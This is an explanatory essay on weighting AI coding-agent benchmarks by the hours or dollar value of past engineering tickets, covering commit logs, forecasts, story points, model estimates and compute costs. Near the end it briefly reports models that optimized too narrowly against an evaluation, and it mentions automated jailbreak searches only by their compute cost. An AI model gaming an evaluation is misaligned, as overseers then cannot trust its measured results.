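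Open-source projects rarely keep timesheets, so the OpenStack estimate could not be compared with a true total. The estimate for late 2013 corresponds to about 440 people working full-time, while the project's foundation counted over 250 professional developers. Members of the project called the estimate reasonable. Part-time contributors may explain the gap, but a wide range of other estimates would also have passed such a loose check.

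A company has a better check because it knows how many hours its engineers worked. If the reconstructed hours for a quarter exceed that total, the method is double-counting or its allowance is too generous. If they fall well short, the difference is meetings, management and work that the records missed.

### Work that leaves no trace

Missing hours distort a weighted score only when some items lose a larger share of their hours than others. If the agent fails the items that lose the most, its score comes out too high. Suppose the engineer who traced the overnight slowdown in the invented list spent 12 more hours on ideas that led nowhere, and the records missed them. The agent failed this ticket, so its real score is 18 out of 66 hours, or 27%, instead of 33%.

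Failed experiments are likely to have this effect, because they concentrate in research and difficult debugging. Meta's metric leaves out editing that never leads to a commit, and commits that never make it into a diff. Beller and colleagues describe such time as potentially "wasteful", which may be fair when the aim is to improve tools. But in research, finding out that an idea doesn't work is often the result, and it can take most of the time. A failed experiment that never had a ticket is missing from the benchmark.

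The session method similarly undervalues tickets that need a lot of reading and diagnosis but only a short fix. If an engineer spends two days finding the cause of a crash and then changes one line, the method counts one hour. Editor logs can also miss work done outside the editor. Di Rosa, Mocci and D'Ambros point out in *Visualizing Interaction Data Inside & Outside the IDE to Characterize Developer Productivity* that leaving the editor is sometimes part of the task, for instance when a developer consults documentation. Google's system therefore counts searches and documentation between two file saves as investigation time.

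Waiting for training runs can bias the weights in either direction. If the 11:30 commit in the example launched a three-hour run, the four-hour threshold counts the whole run as labour, which gives tickets with long runs too much weight. A narrow threshold drops the run entirely, even if the engineer spent it watching for signs of failure. Google's sessions use only actions that a person initiates, which correctly excludes idle waiting but also excludes time spent reading a graph. The ticket's owner can often say whether they were working or waiting during a run, and the training cluster's logs at least record when a job was running.

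Weights based on commits are too low for tickets that needed a lot of discussion because the requirements were unclear or several people had to agree. An hour-long meeting of five people takes five person-hours, none of which appear in the commits. Calendars help only a little. Google's system excludes private meetings and those with more than 15 attendees, misses unscheduled ones, and doesn't link meetings to particular code changes. If agents do worse on these tickets, which seems likely, leaving out the discussion time makes their weighted score too high.

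A logged sample can correct some of this if it covers different kinds of tickets. Engineers would record everything they do for each ticket, including reading, failed attempts and conversations, and the evaluator would compare their totals with the reconstruction. If the reconstruction recovers 80% of the logged hours for new features but 50% for debugging, the evaluator can multiply the reconstructed hours by 1.25 for new features and by 2 for debugging. Google gave its engineers a practice session of two to three hours before the diary day, which is worth copying because people forget to write things down.

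### Records from 2025 onwards

The methods so far assume that a person did the work between two commits, an assumption that has become much weaker since coding agents spread in 2025. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). In the Atari project, coding agents ran around the clock, so the 137 hours from the session method mostly measure how long the agents were active. The engineers' own hours could be far fewer.

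Tool logs have the opposite problem. They may record an engineer's time correctly, but with an agent's help that time can be shorter than the task would take a person alone. An agent's success then reduces the weight of the tickets it can do. Suppose engineers had used an agent on the ten invented tickets, and it had halved their hours on the eight it can complete but saved no time on the other two. The agent's weighted score would be 9 hours out of 45, or 20%, instead of 33%, because engineers were already using it.

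Some of the remaining human effort also moves to work that a commit-based method misses. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) predicts that developers' expertise will shift from writing code to prompting and reviewing. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' AI spending measures, looked at work that engineers did only because they had an agent. It found that much of this work led to understanding before it led to a commit, or never led to a commit. In some cases, prompting and reviewing took more time than the agent saved.

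The simplest remedy is to use only tickets that people finished before agents became common. A cut-off at the end of 2024 excludes most agent-written changes but still includes code written with earlier autocomplete assistants, and *The Ground Is Shifting* notes that a function written with such an assistant leaves the same trace as one written by hand. The old tickets also reflect the codebase and priorities of their time. The tool logs may also be deleted. Google deletes individual records after three years, so a company with the same policy would by now have lost everything from before October 2023 and would lose the last of its 2024 logs at the end of 2027. It would need to calculate the hours for its finished tickets before then.

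Another option is to keep recent tickets and remove those that agents worked on, but agents are hard to identify reliably. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) offers rules for finding their traces in files, commits, issues and pull requests, and says the main difficulty is that agents are varied and change quickly. Users can also remove the most obvious trace, the agent's signature. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that Claude Code lets them replace it with any text and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets them switch it off. Without signatures, a detector has to rely mainly on the size of the change and the commit message. The typical Claude Code message has 73 words, against 10 for a human one, but some of these signals become less useful over time unless the detector is retrained. Removing agent-written changes would also bias the set,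 because the remaining tickets would tend to be those that engineers didn't trust an agent to do.

Recording authorship at commit time is more dependable. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, uses a tool that saves checkpoints during the work and calculates how much of the committed code came from the agent. That share shows which tickets' hours need correcting, but not how long a person would have taken without help.

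To find that out, engineers have to do some current tickets without AI and log their hours. The evaluator should draw these tickets at random within each size group, since volunteers would probably choose short ones. At the average of 5.4 hours in the invented list, 50 tickets would take 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one engineer's time. The longest tickets affect the weighted score most, but because they take so long to repeat, a team will be tempted to use engineers' estimates for them instead of logged hours. Engineers who now use agents every day may also have become slower without them, in which case even a careful log would overstate the hours these tickets would have taken in 2024.

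## Using effort estimates and story points when hours were not recorded

Engineers are least willing to repeat the longest tickets with a timer running, and many old tickets have too few commits to reconstruct their hours. An evaluator can instead use the hours the developer forecast before starting, or the story points the team assigned, which measure a ticket's relative size. If neither exists, a language model can read the ticket and guess the hours. None of these methods is reliable for an individual ticket. The effect of their errors on a weighted score depends on whether the errors are correlated with the agent's success.

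### Developers' forecasts

A forecast is most useful when someone wrote it down before the work began and then logged the hours. Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that built insurance systems, did this for over ten years. A developer picked up a task, read the requirements and entered an estimate in hours. Once the client approved it, the company's software locked the estimate, and the developers recorded the time they spent. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, examined about 10,100 of these tasks, estimated by 22 developers. The best simple fit was

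$$\text{actual hours} = 1.1 \times (\text{forecast hours})^{0.87}$$

This explains over 70% of the variance when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 hour to 2 is as large as the step from 10 to 20. The correlation is therefore at least 0.84, which is high for guesses made in advance.

The exponent matters more to a benchmark than the 1.1, which multiplies every weight equally and cancels out. The exponent is below 1, so actual hours grow more slowly than forecast hours. Tasks that developers expected to take 1 hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those expected to take 100 hours took 63. Forecasts would therefore give the longer task 100 times the weight of the shorter one, while the recorded averages give it 46 times the weight. When Jones and Cullum gave each project its own multiplier, the values ranged from 0.6 to 1.5, so the same forecast could mean 2.5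 times as many hours in one project as in another.

These figures probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Developers had given up on the built-in timer and entered their hours at the end of the day. From 5pm, they received increasingly urgent emails if they had not accounted for seven hours. Someone who had forecast seven hours and spent most of a day on the task could easily write down seven. In the first five rows of data that Jones and Cullum print, four recorded times equal the forecast exactly.

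Software projects use about 30% more effort than forecast, and this has hardly improved since the 1980s, according to Magne Jørgensen's InfoQ article *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, an earlier paper by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of projects overran their effort or schedule, with an average overrun of 30–40%. The often-quoted average overrun of 89% comes from the Standish Group, and Jørgensen thinks its early samples contained too many troubled projects.

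A uniform overrun of 30% would leave a weighted score unchanged, but overruns are concentrated where suppliers compete on price, because clients tend to choose the bidder who has underestimated. Jørgensen reports no such tendency for in-house development, and sometimes the reverse. A company that pools its own tickets with contractors' tickets and weights both by forecasts could therefore give the contractors' work only about three quarters of the weight it should have.

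Estimates also drift toward any number the estimator has just seen, such as a budget or the figure a client hopes for, and Jørgensen knows of no reliable way to undo the effect. People estimating hours for a benchmark should therefore not see the agent's running time or the dates on which the ticket opened and closed. He finds that averaging independent estimates from people with different backgrounds improves accuracy. Formulas are not clearly better than people, since expert judgement was more accurate on average than formal models in ten of sixteen studies in Jorgensen (2007), *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort*.

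### Remembered hours

When no one recorded a forecast, the evaluator can ask engineers afterwards how long a ticket took. A randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows which of these recollections are unreliable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

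The developers' forecasts for single tasks were informative, with a correlation with actual time of 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. These correlations are respectable because most tasks took around two hours, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were much less accurate. Before the work they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

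The "actual" times in this trial were also self-reports, which developers gave after finishing each task. Becker and colleagues checked part of the data against screen recordings, and discarded recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The trial therefore shows that the same people can report hours task by task and still misjudge how AI changed those hours. It does not show that people forget how long a task took. An evaluator should ask for hours as soon as a ticket closes, and should be wary of answers to "how long would this have taken you without AI?", although that is the answer a benchmark built from recent tickets most needs.

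METR (2025) described the developers' poor estimates of the speedup as a more robust result than the slowdown itself, and that judgment has held up well. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR (2026) considers even this a weak signal, for reasons that also affect anyone who tries to time a sample of tickets.

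GDPval reports two average times for its 220 public tasks, 6.7 and 9.5 hours, and the gap may exist because different people supplied the hours. The 6.7 average comes from the task writers' own corrected reports. The 9.5 average is in the summary table with scores for quality, difficulty and representativeness from occupational experts who rated each task, so it appears to be the average of those experts' estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues do not comment on the gap. The task writers' average may be lower because they had done the work and knew shortcuts that a reader of the brief would not expect, or because they forgot the parts that went badly.

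The difference comes to about 600 hours over 220 tasks. The median in the summary table is 5 hours and the longest task is 100 hours, so disagreement about a few long tasks could account for much of the difference.

### Story points

Many software teams estimate work in story points instead of hours. The team chooses a familiar ticket as a reference, gives it a value such as 2, and asks whether each new ticket is about the same size, twice as big or larger. Most teams allow only certain values, often 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. In "planning poker", each member chooses a card privately and all reveal them together, so that nobody anchors on the most senior person's guess. The team then counts how many points it finishes in a typical sprint, a work period of a week or two, and uses that count to plan the next one.

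Within one team, story points work as weights as long as they are proportional to hours, because the conversion rate cancels out. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) tested this in *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort*, using 37,440 tickets from 37 open-source projects. The correlation between points and development time was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. They had to approximate the development time for many tickets, but found similar results where the actual time was available. They also checked whether tickets with more points took proportionally longer, and found that estimators misjudged the size in 78% of cases.

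Even carefully assigned points compress the differences between tickets. Suppose the team in the invented example had given its ten tickets 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 points, in the order of the list. Because the scale has nothing below 1, the pipeline would weigh only 13 times as much as the typo, although it took 48 times as long. The agent would score 16 points out of 37, or 43%, instead of the 33% that the recorded hours give.

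Points from different teams cannot be added together, because each team chose its own reference ticket. Suppose team A finished 40 points of work in 20 hours, and team B finished 20 points in 40 hours. If an agent can do all of A's tickets and none of B's, its score is 40/60, or 67%, by points and 20/60, or 33%, by hours. Commeyne, Abran and Djouab argue more generally in *Effort Estimation with Story Points and COSMIC Function Points* that story points do not allow comparison across projects or organizations. They favour a standardized measure of software size, and the source is a page from the body that promotes that measure, but their objection to points is sound. Converting each team's points into hours using that team's own timed tickets solves the problem to the extent that the points are reliable.

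Teams can also change story points after planning. Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022) found that points changed for an average of 10% of items in seven open-source projects. A later value may reflect what the developer learned while doing the work, so an evaluator should consistently use either the last value set before work began or the final value for every ticket.

Filling in missing story points automatically is not a good solution. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022) replicated an earlier deep-learning study and found that a model predicting points from a ticket's text beat a constant guess of the median in only 8 of 42 cases.

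### Estimates by a language model

A language model can estimate hours directly for thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested this on 1,000 tickets from open-source projects that used JIRA, a common ticket-tracking system. Each ticket had a developer's estimate and a tracked completion time. The prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the ticket's title and description and asked for a number of hours with no explanation. In a second run, the prompt also included ten example tickets with their tracked times.

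| Who estimated | Compared with | Items | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiP developers (Jones and Cullum) | Hours they logged | about 10,100 | at least 0.84 |
| Developers on JIRA tickets (Anthropic) | Tracked hours | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ticket text only (Anthropic) | Tracked hours | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten examples (Anthropic) | Tracked hours | 1,000 | 0.48 |
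| GPT-5 reading agent transcripts (METR) | People's estimates | 34 | 0.83 |

Anthropic calls Claude's estimates only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for ranking tickets, since the rank correlations with tracked time were 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. But weights also depend on the sizes of the estimates, and by the squared log correlations, the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variance and Claude's about 21%. The ten examples raised Claude's log correlation slightly but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39, so they may have helped it judge the general scale but not tell tickets apart. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, since the developers knew the codebase and had seen how long similar tickets took.

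The estimates changed little when Anthropic varied the description of the worker whose time Claude was estimating, with log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between wordings. Despite this consistency, Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones.

The last row of the table measures something different from the others, so its much better result is not directly comparable. In February 2026 METR published a note on 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code. GPT-4o condensed each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for those. To check these estimates, four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for 8 more from the resulting pull requests and issues.

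Nobody timed the 34 pieces of work without AI, so the 0.83 correlation only measures how well a model's guesses agree with people's guesses about how long the work would have taken. The two sets of guesses may share the same mistakes. Even if the 34 samples were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.91, and samples from so few people are not independent. The judge's estimates were typically within two to three times the human ones, and most were too long. METR suggests this is because staff specialize in the work they do and finish it faster than a generic experienced engineer would. It considers the estimates good enough to distinguish a tenfold time saving from none, which is much easier than weighting tickets.

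The judge also had the advantage of seeing the finished code, which Claude did not see in the JIRA test. An evaluator with closed tickets can give a model the same information by including the engineer's merged change in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a test of this against timed work, so it is hard to say how much it would help.

### Noise and bias

As with missing hours, bad estimates bias a weighted score only if they are bad in different ways for the tickets the agent completed and the tickets it failed. Let *S* be the true weighted score. Let *a* be the estimated total hours of the completed tickets divided by their true total, and let *b* be the same ratio for the failed tickets. The score calculated from the estimates, *Ŝ*, then satisfies

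$$\frac{\hat{S}}{1-\hat{S}} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{S}{1-S}$$

Each fraction *S*/(1 − *S*) is the completed share of the hours divided by the failed share, or the odds that a given hour of work belongs to a ticket the agent can do. Using estimates instead of hours multiplies these odds by *a*/*b*. If everyone overestimates by a factor of three, *a* and *b* are both 3, so *a*/*b* is 1 and the score is correct.

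Random errors also leave *a* and *b* about equal when there are many tickets, because they average out within each group, but ten tickets are too few for this. Suppose each estimate for the invented tickets is either double or half the true hours, with equal probability. The eight completed tickets would have about 22.5 estimated hours on average. The two failed ones, which took 12 and 24 hours, could have a total estimate of 18, 36, 54 or 72 hours. The score would then be about 56%, 38%, 29% or 24%, against a true 33%. More tickets reduce this scatter, but noisy weights still make the score less precise than the number of tickets suggests.

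Estimation errors linked to success do not average out, however many tickets there are. Developers who forecast the invented tickets might get the eight easy ones exactly right but underestimate the other two. They forecast 4 hours for the slow training run, which took 12, because nobody knows at the start why a run slows down overnight. They forecast 16 hours for the pipeline, which took 24. The agent fails only these two tickets. For the completed tickets *a* is 1, and for the failed ones *b* is 20/36, or 0.56. The true odds of 18 to 36 become 18 to 20, and the score rises from 33% to 47%. A thousand tickets with the same pattern would also give 47%, with a narrow margin of error that could make the wrong score look reliable.

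Hidden difficulty is probably the most common source of this bias, since whatever surprised the engineer may also defeat the agent. Compression has a similar effect. A log correlation of 0.46 implies that doubling a ticket's real length raises Claude's estimate by at most 38% on average, unless Claude's estimates are more spread out than the true hours. Weights proportional to the square root of the hours would rise by a similar 41% per doubling, and they give the agent a score of 57% on the invented tickets. Forecasts like SiP's, which were too high for long tasks, could push the score the other way because they make *b* larger than *a*.

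Evaluators can also create the link themselves by letting the estimator see the agent's work. METR's judge assigned zero minutes to failed work, which is correct for measuring how much time an agent saved. If someone used such a judge on the agent's own attempts to weight a benchmark, every failed ticket would weigh nothing and every agent that completed at least one ticket would score 100%. An engineer makes a milder version of this error by watching the agent finish a ticket in five minutes and then estimating it as easy. The estimator, whether a person or a model, should see the original ticket and perhaps the engineer's solution, but nothing the agent did.

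### A procedure for estimated weights

Before running the agent, the evaluator should collect estimates for every ticket from at least two people, or from a person and a model, and average them. The evaluator should then obtain real hours for a subsample of tickets, either from reliable old logs or by timing work done without AI.

METR's second trial shows how the subsample can become biased. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. This is another reason for the evaluator, not the engineers, to choose the tickets. The evaluator should also record the hours spent on abandoned tickets instead of dropping them. The sample should include enough tickets that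 the agent failed. If the agent fails 20% of tickets, a random sample of 40 will contain about eight failures, a small number for estimating *b*. Drawing half the sample from the failures gives a better estimate, as long as the engineers don't know which tickets the agent failed.

The evaluator then sorts all the tickets into a few size classes by their estimates, such as up to half a day, up to a day, and longer, and gives each ticket the mean of the timed hours in its class. This removes the false precision of a forecast of 6.5 hours and corrects forecasts that are systematically too high or too low for long tickets. The ordinary mean is important because the score adds hours up. SiP's tasks with a forecast of one hour had an ordinary mean of 1.36 hours and a geometric mean, the typical value on a log scale, of 1.1, so weights taken from a log-scale fit would leave out part of the time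 spent on overruns.

Grouping tickets into size classes does not correct for hidden difficulty. If the first class covers up to 4 hours, the invented slowdown ticket falls in it because its forecast was 4. If the evaluator had timed all ten tickets, the eight in this class would average 3 hours, and the agent would score 27 out of 54, or 50%, which is further from the true score than the result from the raw forecasts. The evaluator has to compare the timed hours of completed and failed tickets inside each class, and use separate means where they clearly differ. Here the completed small tickets average 1.7 hours and the failed one took 12, so using separate means brings the score back to 33%. If a class has only a few timed failures, the separate means will be rough, and the evaluator should say so.

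Finally, the score should appear under every set of weights that the evaluator could reasonably have used:

| Weights for the ten invented tickets | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Compressed estimates (square roots of the hours) | 57% |
| Size classes built from forecasts, one mean per class | 50% |
| Forecast hours | 47% |
| Story points | 43% |
| Recorded hours, or size classes with separate means | 33% |

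Jørgensen reports that the ranges people give for their own estimates are consistently too narrow, and recommends setting them from past errors instead. The evaluator can do this by taking the ratios of actual to estimated hours in the timed subsample, assigning one at random to each untimed ticket, recalculating the score, and repeating the assignment and recalculation a few thousand times. Untimed tickets that were completed should get ratios from completed timed tickets, and failed ones from failed timed tickets. Otherwise the scores will reflect the noise in the estimates but not their bias. If two agents keep the same order under every set of weights, more accurate hours would probably not change the comparison. If the order changes, the most useful next step is to time the few long tickets on which the two agents differ.

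## Putting a price on an engineer's hour in a frontier lab

After assigning hours to each ticket, an evaluator who wants to weight the score by dollars has to choose a price per hour. A single price would cancel out of the weighted score, so the price affects the score only if it varies between tickets. Pay probably varies between a lab's engineers by a factor of a few, but the computing hardware that depends on a ticket can vary by a factor of thousands. A price that includes hardware can therefore change the score far more than one based on wages.

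| Price of an hour | What it assumes | What makes it differ between tickets |
|---|---|---|
| National median wage | An hour in one occupation is worth the same everywhere | The occupation of the person who did the ticket |
| Freelance payout divided by hours | A client and a freelancer agreed on a fee for this piece of work | Skill, urgency and competition between freelancers |
| The lab's full cost per employee | The lab would otherwise pay one of its own engineers to do it | Seniority and the value of the employee's shares |
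| Compute-leveraged value | An hour is worth what it adds to the use of the lab's hardware | The size of the cluster and how long it would have stood idle |

### Wages, fees and payroll

GDPval uses the national median wage, which anyone can look up and nobody at the lab can influence. But Patwardhan and colleagues say it probably understates the market cost of their own experts, and the gap is presumably wider at a frontier lab, which competes for a small group of specialists. A wage also leaves out the employer's other costs, such as shares, health insurance and payroll taxes.

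The wage also has only one value per occupation, as in GDPval. If software developers did all ten tickets in the invented list, a single rate would replace the $80 and $160 rates, and the agent's score would rise from 25% back to 33%, the same as weighting by hours alone.

Freelance payouts can vary by ticket, but a lab's own tickets seldom have payouts. Most require access to private code and clusters, so the lab can't post them on a public marketplace to see what people would charge. An evaluator would have to use prices from similar outside jobs, and the closest public match may be a poor one. For example, the $22 an hour in the Remote Labor Index is for projects such as animations and 3D models.

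A lab that wants to know how much of its payroll an agent could cover would naturally price an engineer's hour at the full cost of employing them. That cost includes salary, bonus, shares, benefits and a portion of office and recruiting costs. A hypothetical engineer who costs $600,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $300 an hour. OpenAI's safety reports describe the company's internal test items by how long people took to do them, but don't give those people's pay, so an outsider has to assume a figure.

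Paying engineers partly in shares makes this price unstable. Suppose half of the $600,000 is shares, valued on the day the lab granted them, and the company's valuation has since tripled. At today's value, the same engineer costs $1.2 million a year, or $600 an hour. A newly hired colleague with the same skills still costs $300 an hour, so the earlier hire's tickets get twice the weight for reasons unrelated to the work. Using one average cost for each level of seniority removes most of this distortion.

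### A payout is a price and a lower bound on value

A fee says something about both sides of the deal. Let *c* be the least the freelancer would accept, *p* the fee and *v* the most the client would pay rather than go without. The two people only agree if

$$c \le p \le v$$

so the fee shows that the work was worth at least *p* to the client. It doesn't show how much more it was worth, and competition between freelancers pushes *p* down towards *c*.

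In an invented example, an online shop's checkout page breaks and the shop loses $3,000 of profit a day. Several freelancers offer to repair it for around $500, and the shop hires one. Another client pays $500 for a set of icons and would have refused to pay $550. A benchmark weighted by payouts gives both jobs the same weight, although the repair earns back its fee within hours. If the shop had found someone to do the repair for $200, the more valuable job would even have received the lower weight.

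The bound applies only to the value the client expected when agreeing to the fee. A client who commissions a logo and never uses it has paid more than the work turned out to be worth. The bound also doesn't cover the Remote Labor Index prices that freelancers estimated themselves, because no client agreed to them.

A price also depends on the buyer. Mazeika and colleagues could buy copies of past projects for a small fraction of the original fees because they wanted samples for a test, whereas the original clients wanted work they could use. Their formula for dollars earned counts the cost of the human deliverable as the project's value, so "replacement cost" would be a more accurate name for the weight.

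A lab that pays an engineer $300 an hour expects to get at least that much back per hour on average over the year, but the return on a particular afternoon may be close to zero or very large.

### Compute-leveraged value

Compute-leveraged value is meant to measure that return in the use of expensive hardware, where it is easiest to count. Training and testing AI models takes large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and a small fault can leave thousands of them idle. OpenAI says it tests its models on debugging partly because bugs in an experiment can waste compute and make it much slower to test a hypothesis.

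Consider an invented fix. An engineer spends 4 hours on it at a full cost of $300 an hour, which comes to $1,200. Without the fix, 2,000 GPUs would have stood idle for another 10 hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the idle time would have cost

$$2{,}000 \times 10 \times \$2.50 = \$50{,}000$$

or about 42 times the engineer's pay. But this credits the engineer with the whole loss, as if nobody else could have done anything about it. Suppose a colleague would have found the fault two hours later. The engineer then saved only two hours of idling, and the credit falls to

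$$2{,}000 \times 2 \times \$2.50 = \$10{,}000$$

The value of an item is the difference between the actual outcome and the next-best one. If a colleague would otherwise have done the work, their hours would have been paid too, so the labour costs roughly cancel.

| Price | Per hour | The four-hour fix |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the Remote Labor Index | $22 | $88 |
| Average in GDPval | $45 | $180 |
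| Lab's full cost (invented) | $300 | $1,200 |
| Idle hardware, if a colleague fixes it two hours later | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Idle hardware, if nobody else finds the fault | $12,500 | $50,000 |

The $10,000 may still be too high. If other teams' waiting jobs can fill half the GPUs while the fault lasts, the saving falls to $5,000. For a lab that owns its chips, the $2.50 is an opportunity cost. It represents the experiments that could have run in those hours, which may have been worth more or less than the rental price.

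A weight fixed in advance also ignores how long the agent takes. The engineer finished 4 hours after starting, and the colleague would have finished at hour 6. An agent that took 7 hours to pass the hidden tests would get the full $10,000 weight, even though it would have saved nothing. An agent that passed in one hour would get the same $10,000, although it would have saved $15,000 more in idle time than the engineer did. A score based on idle hardware should therefore record how long the agent took as well as whether it passed.

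Adding the fix to the ten invented tickets as an eleventh shows how these prices affect a score. The original ten keep their payroll prices, which total $7,680, including $1,920 for the tickets the agent completed.

| Price given to the fix | Score if the agent makes the fix | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 35% | 22% |
| $10,000 | 67% | 11% |
| $50,000 | 90% | 3% |

At the payroll price, this ticket's result moves the score by 14 points. At $50,000, it moves the score by 87 points, and the other ten tickets have little effect. If the agent succeeds, the score changes by 23 points depending on whether we assume a colleague would have stepped in, which nobody can observe.

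### How much compute an hour of work directs

The size of these values in practice depends on how much hardware each researcher directs. The direct measure would be a lab's research compute divided by its research staff's hours. OpenAI's safety reports don't provide this ratio, but they give the compute used for one kind of work.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. The GPU-hours are counted in units of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Assuming $1 per hour for such an old chip, the search cost about $700,000, the same as 2,300 hours of an engineer at $300 an hour. If ten people had spent a month on the search, about 1,600 hours in all, they would have directed about 440 GPU-hours per hour of work. The headcount is a guess, and safety testing may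 use much more or much less compute per person than the rest of the lab's research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a lower figure for the next model, an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion of the same kind of testing. That figure leaves out the models that generated the attacks, so the two totals aren't comparable. OpenAI also says that better methods, including attackers that need less compute, now let it test more effectively on a given budget, which is a small example of research effort replacing hardware.

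### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists disagree about how far this can go in AI research, and the answer affects what an engineer's hour is worth. They describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A common model combines labour *L* and compute *K* into research output *Y*. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is

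$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of labour can keep making progress on a fixed cluster. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *K*. Starting from one unit of each input, the model gives these results:

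| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Rise in the value of an extra hour if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 78% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 21% |

Those who expect a high σ argue that researchers can save compute by writing faster code, running smaller experiments, stopping bad runs early and catching bugs before launch. Those who expect a low σ argue that researchers still have to run experiments to test ideas, and that some effects only show up in large models. As the best models grow, each informative experiment needs more hardware, so a fixed cluster can run fewer of them and additional researchers have to wait their turn. Much of the dispute is about whether findings from small experiments hold in large ones.

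OpenAI's NanoGPT test gives some evidence on whether engineers' labour can replace compute. An agent gets one GPU and has to train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it reaches the target in about 28% of the original time, and the same GPU can do about 3.6 times as many runs. Here labour clearly replaces compute. But OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't demonstrate an ability to design, derisk and operate training runs at frontier scale, which is what the disagreement is about.

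Another test, PostTrainBench Lite, gives an agent five hours and one GPU to improve an existing model. OpenAI reports that two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, ran experiments better than GPT-5.5 but often settled on a narrow set of strategies. When set to reason for longer, current and earlier models sometimes optimized too narrowly against the evaluation and got worse results. So extra thought did not reliably help when the hardware budget stayed the same. This is only weak evidence for a low σ, because poor research judgement would have the same effect whatever the budget.

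The last column of the table is the most relevant to a benchmark. An hour becomes more valuable when the lab buys more compute, and the increase is larger if labour and compute are complements. If every hour gained value in the same proportion, the increase would cancel out of the score. In practice, new hardware goes to particular teams, so the tickets of a team that trains large models gain weight while those of a team that maintains a dashboard don't. Weights calculated for one year's cluster will therefore be out of date once the lab expands it.

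### Delay cost and OpenAI-Proof Q&A

An item's delay cost includes idle hardware, but people may also be waiting, and a model that comes out later may earn less or lose customers to a competitor. The loss from a later release can be the largest part and is by far the hardest to estimate. The delay costs nothing if the project had other work to do and would have finished on the same date anyway.

When delays overlap, it is hard to assign the loss to each one. Suppose two separate faults each stop the same 2,000 GPUs for the same 10 hours. Valuing each fault at the full loss gives a total of $100,000, twice the $50,000 the lab lost. Valuing each by what repairing it alone would have saved gives zero, because the other fault would still have stopped the GPUs. An evaluator can split the $50,000 evenly between them, but the split is a convention, and it would credit an agent that repaired only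 one fault with $25,000 it had not saved.

OpenAI avoided putting a price on engineers' time in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, its set of 20 past bottlenecks. It chose problems that had each caused a delay of at least a day and counted them equally. Some of them influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. Each problem also took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, which is where the name comes from. The problems include unexplained drops in performance, odd readings during training and subtle bugs. The model gets a container with the code and files left over from the original runs, and has one attempt to find and explain the cause.

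Using delay as a threshold gives a weight of 1 to every problem that delayed work by a day or more and 0 to every other problem. Someone only has to judge whether a problem crossed that threshold, which is much easier than deciding whether it cost $10,000 or $50,000. But a problem that held up a launch for two weeks counts the same as one that caused a one-day delay. The score also leaves out the hundreds of smaller faults that delayed projects by an hour each, which together may have caused more delay.

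Models did badly on it. In its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex as the best of three models, at 5.8%, or slightly more than one of the 20 problems on average. That sentence may have been carried over from an earlier report, because when OpenAI first published the GPT-5.5 report in April 2026, the introduction to its self-improvement tests still referred to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

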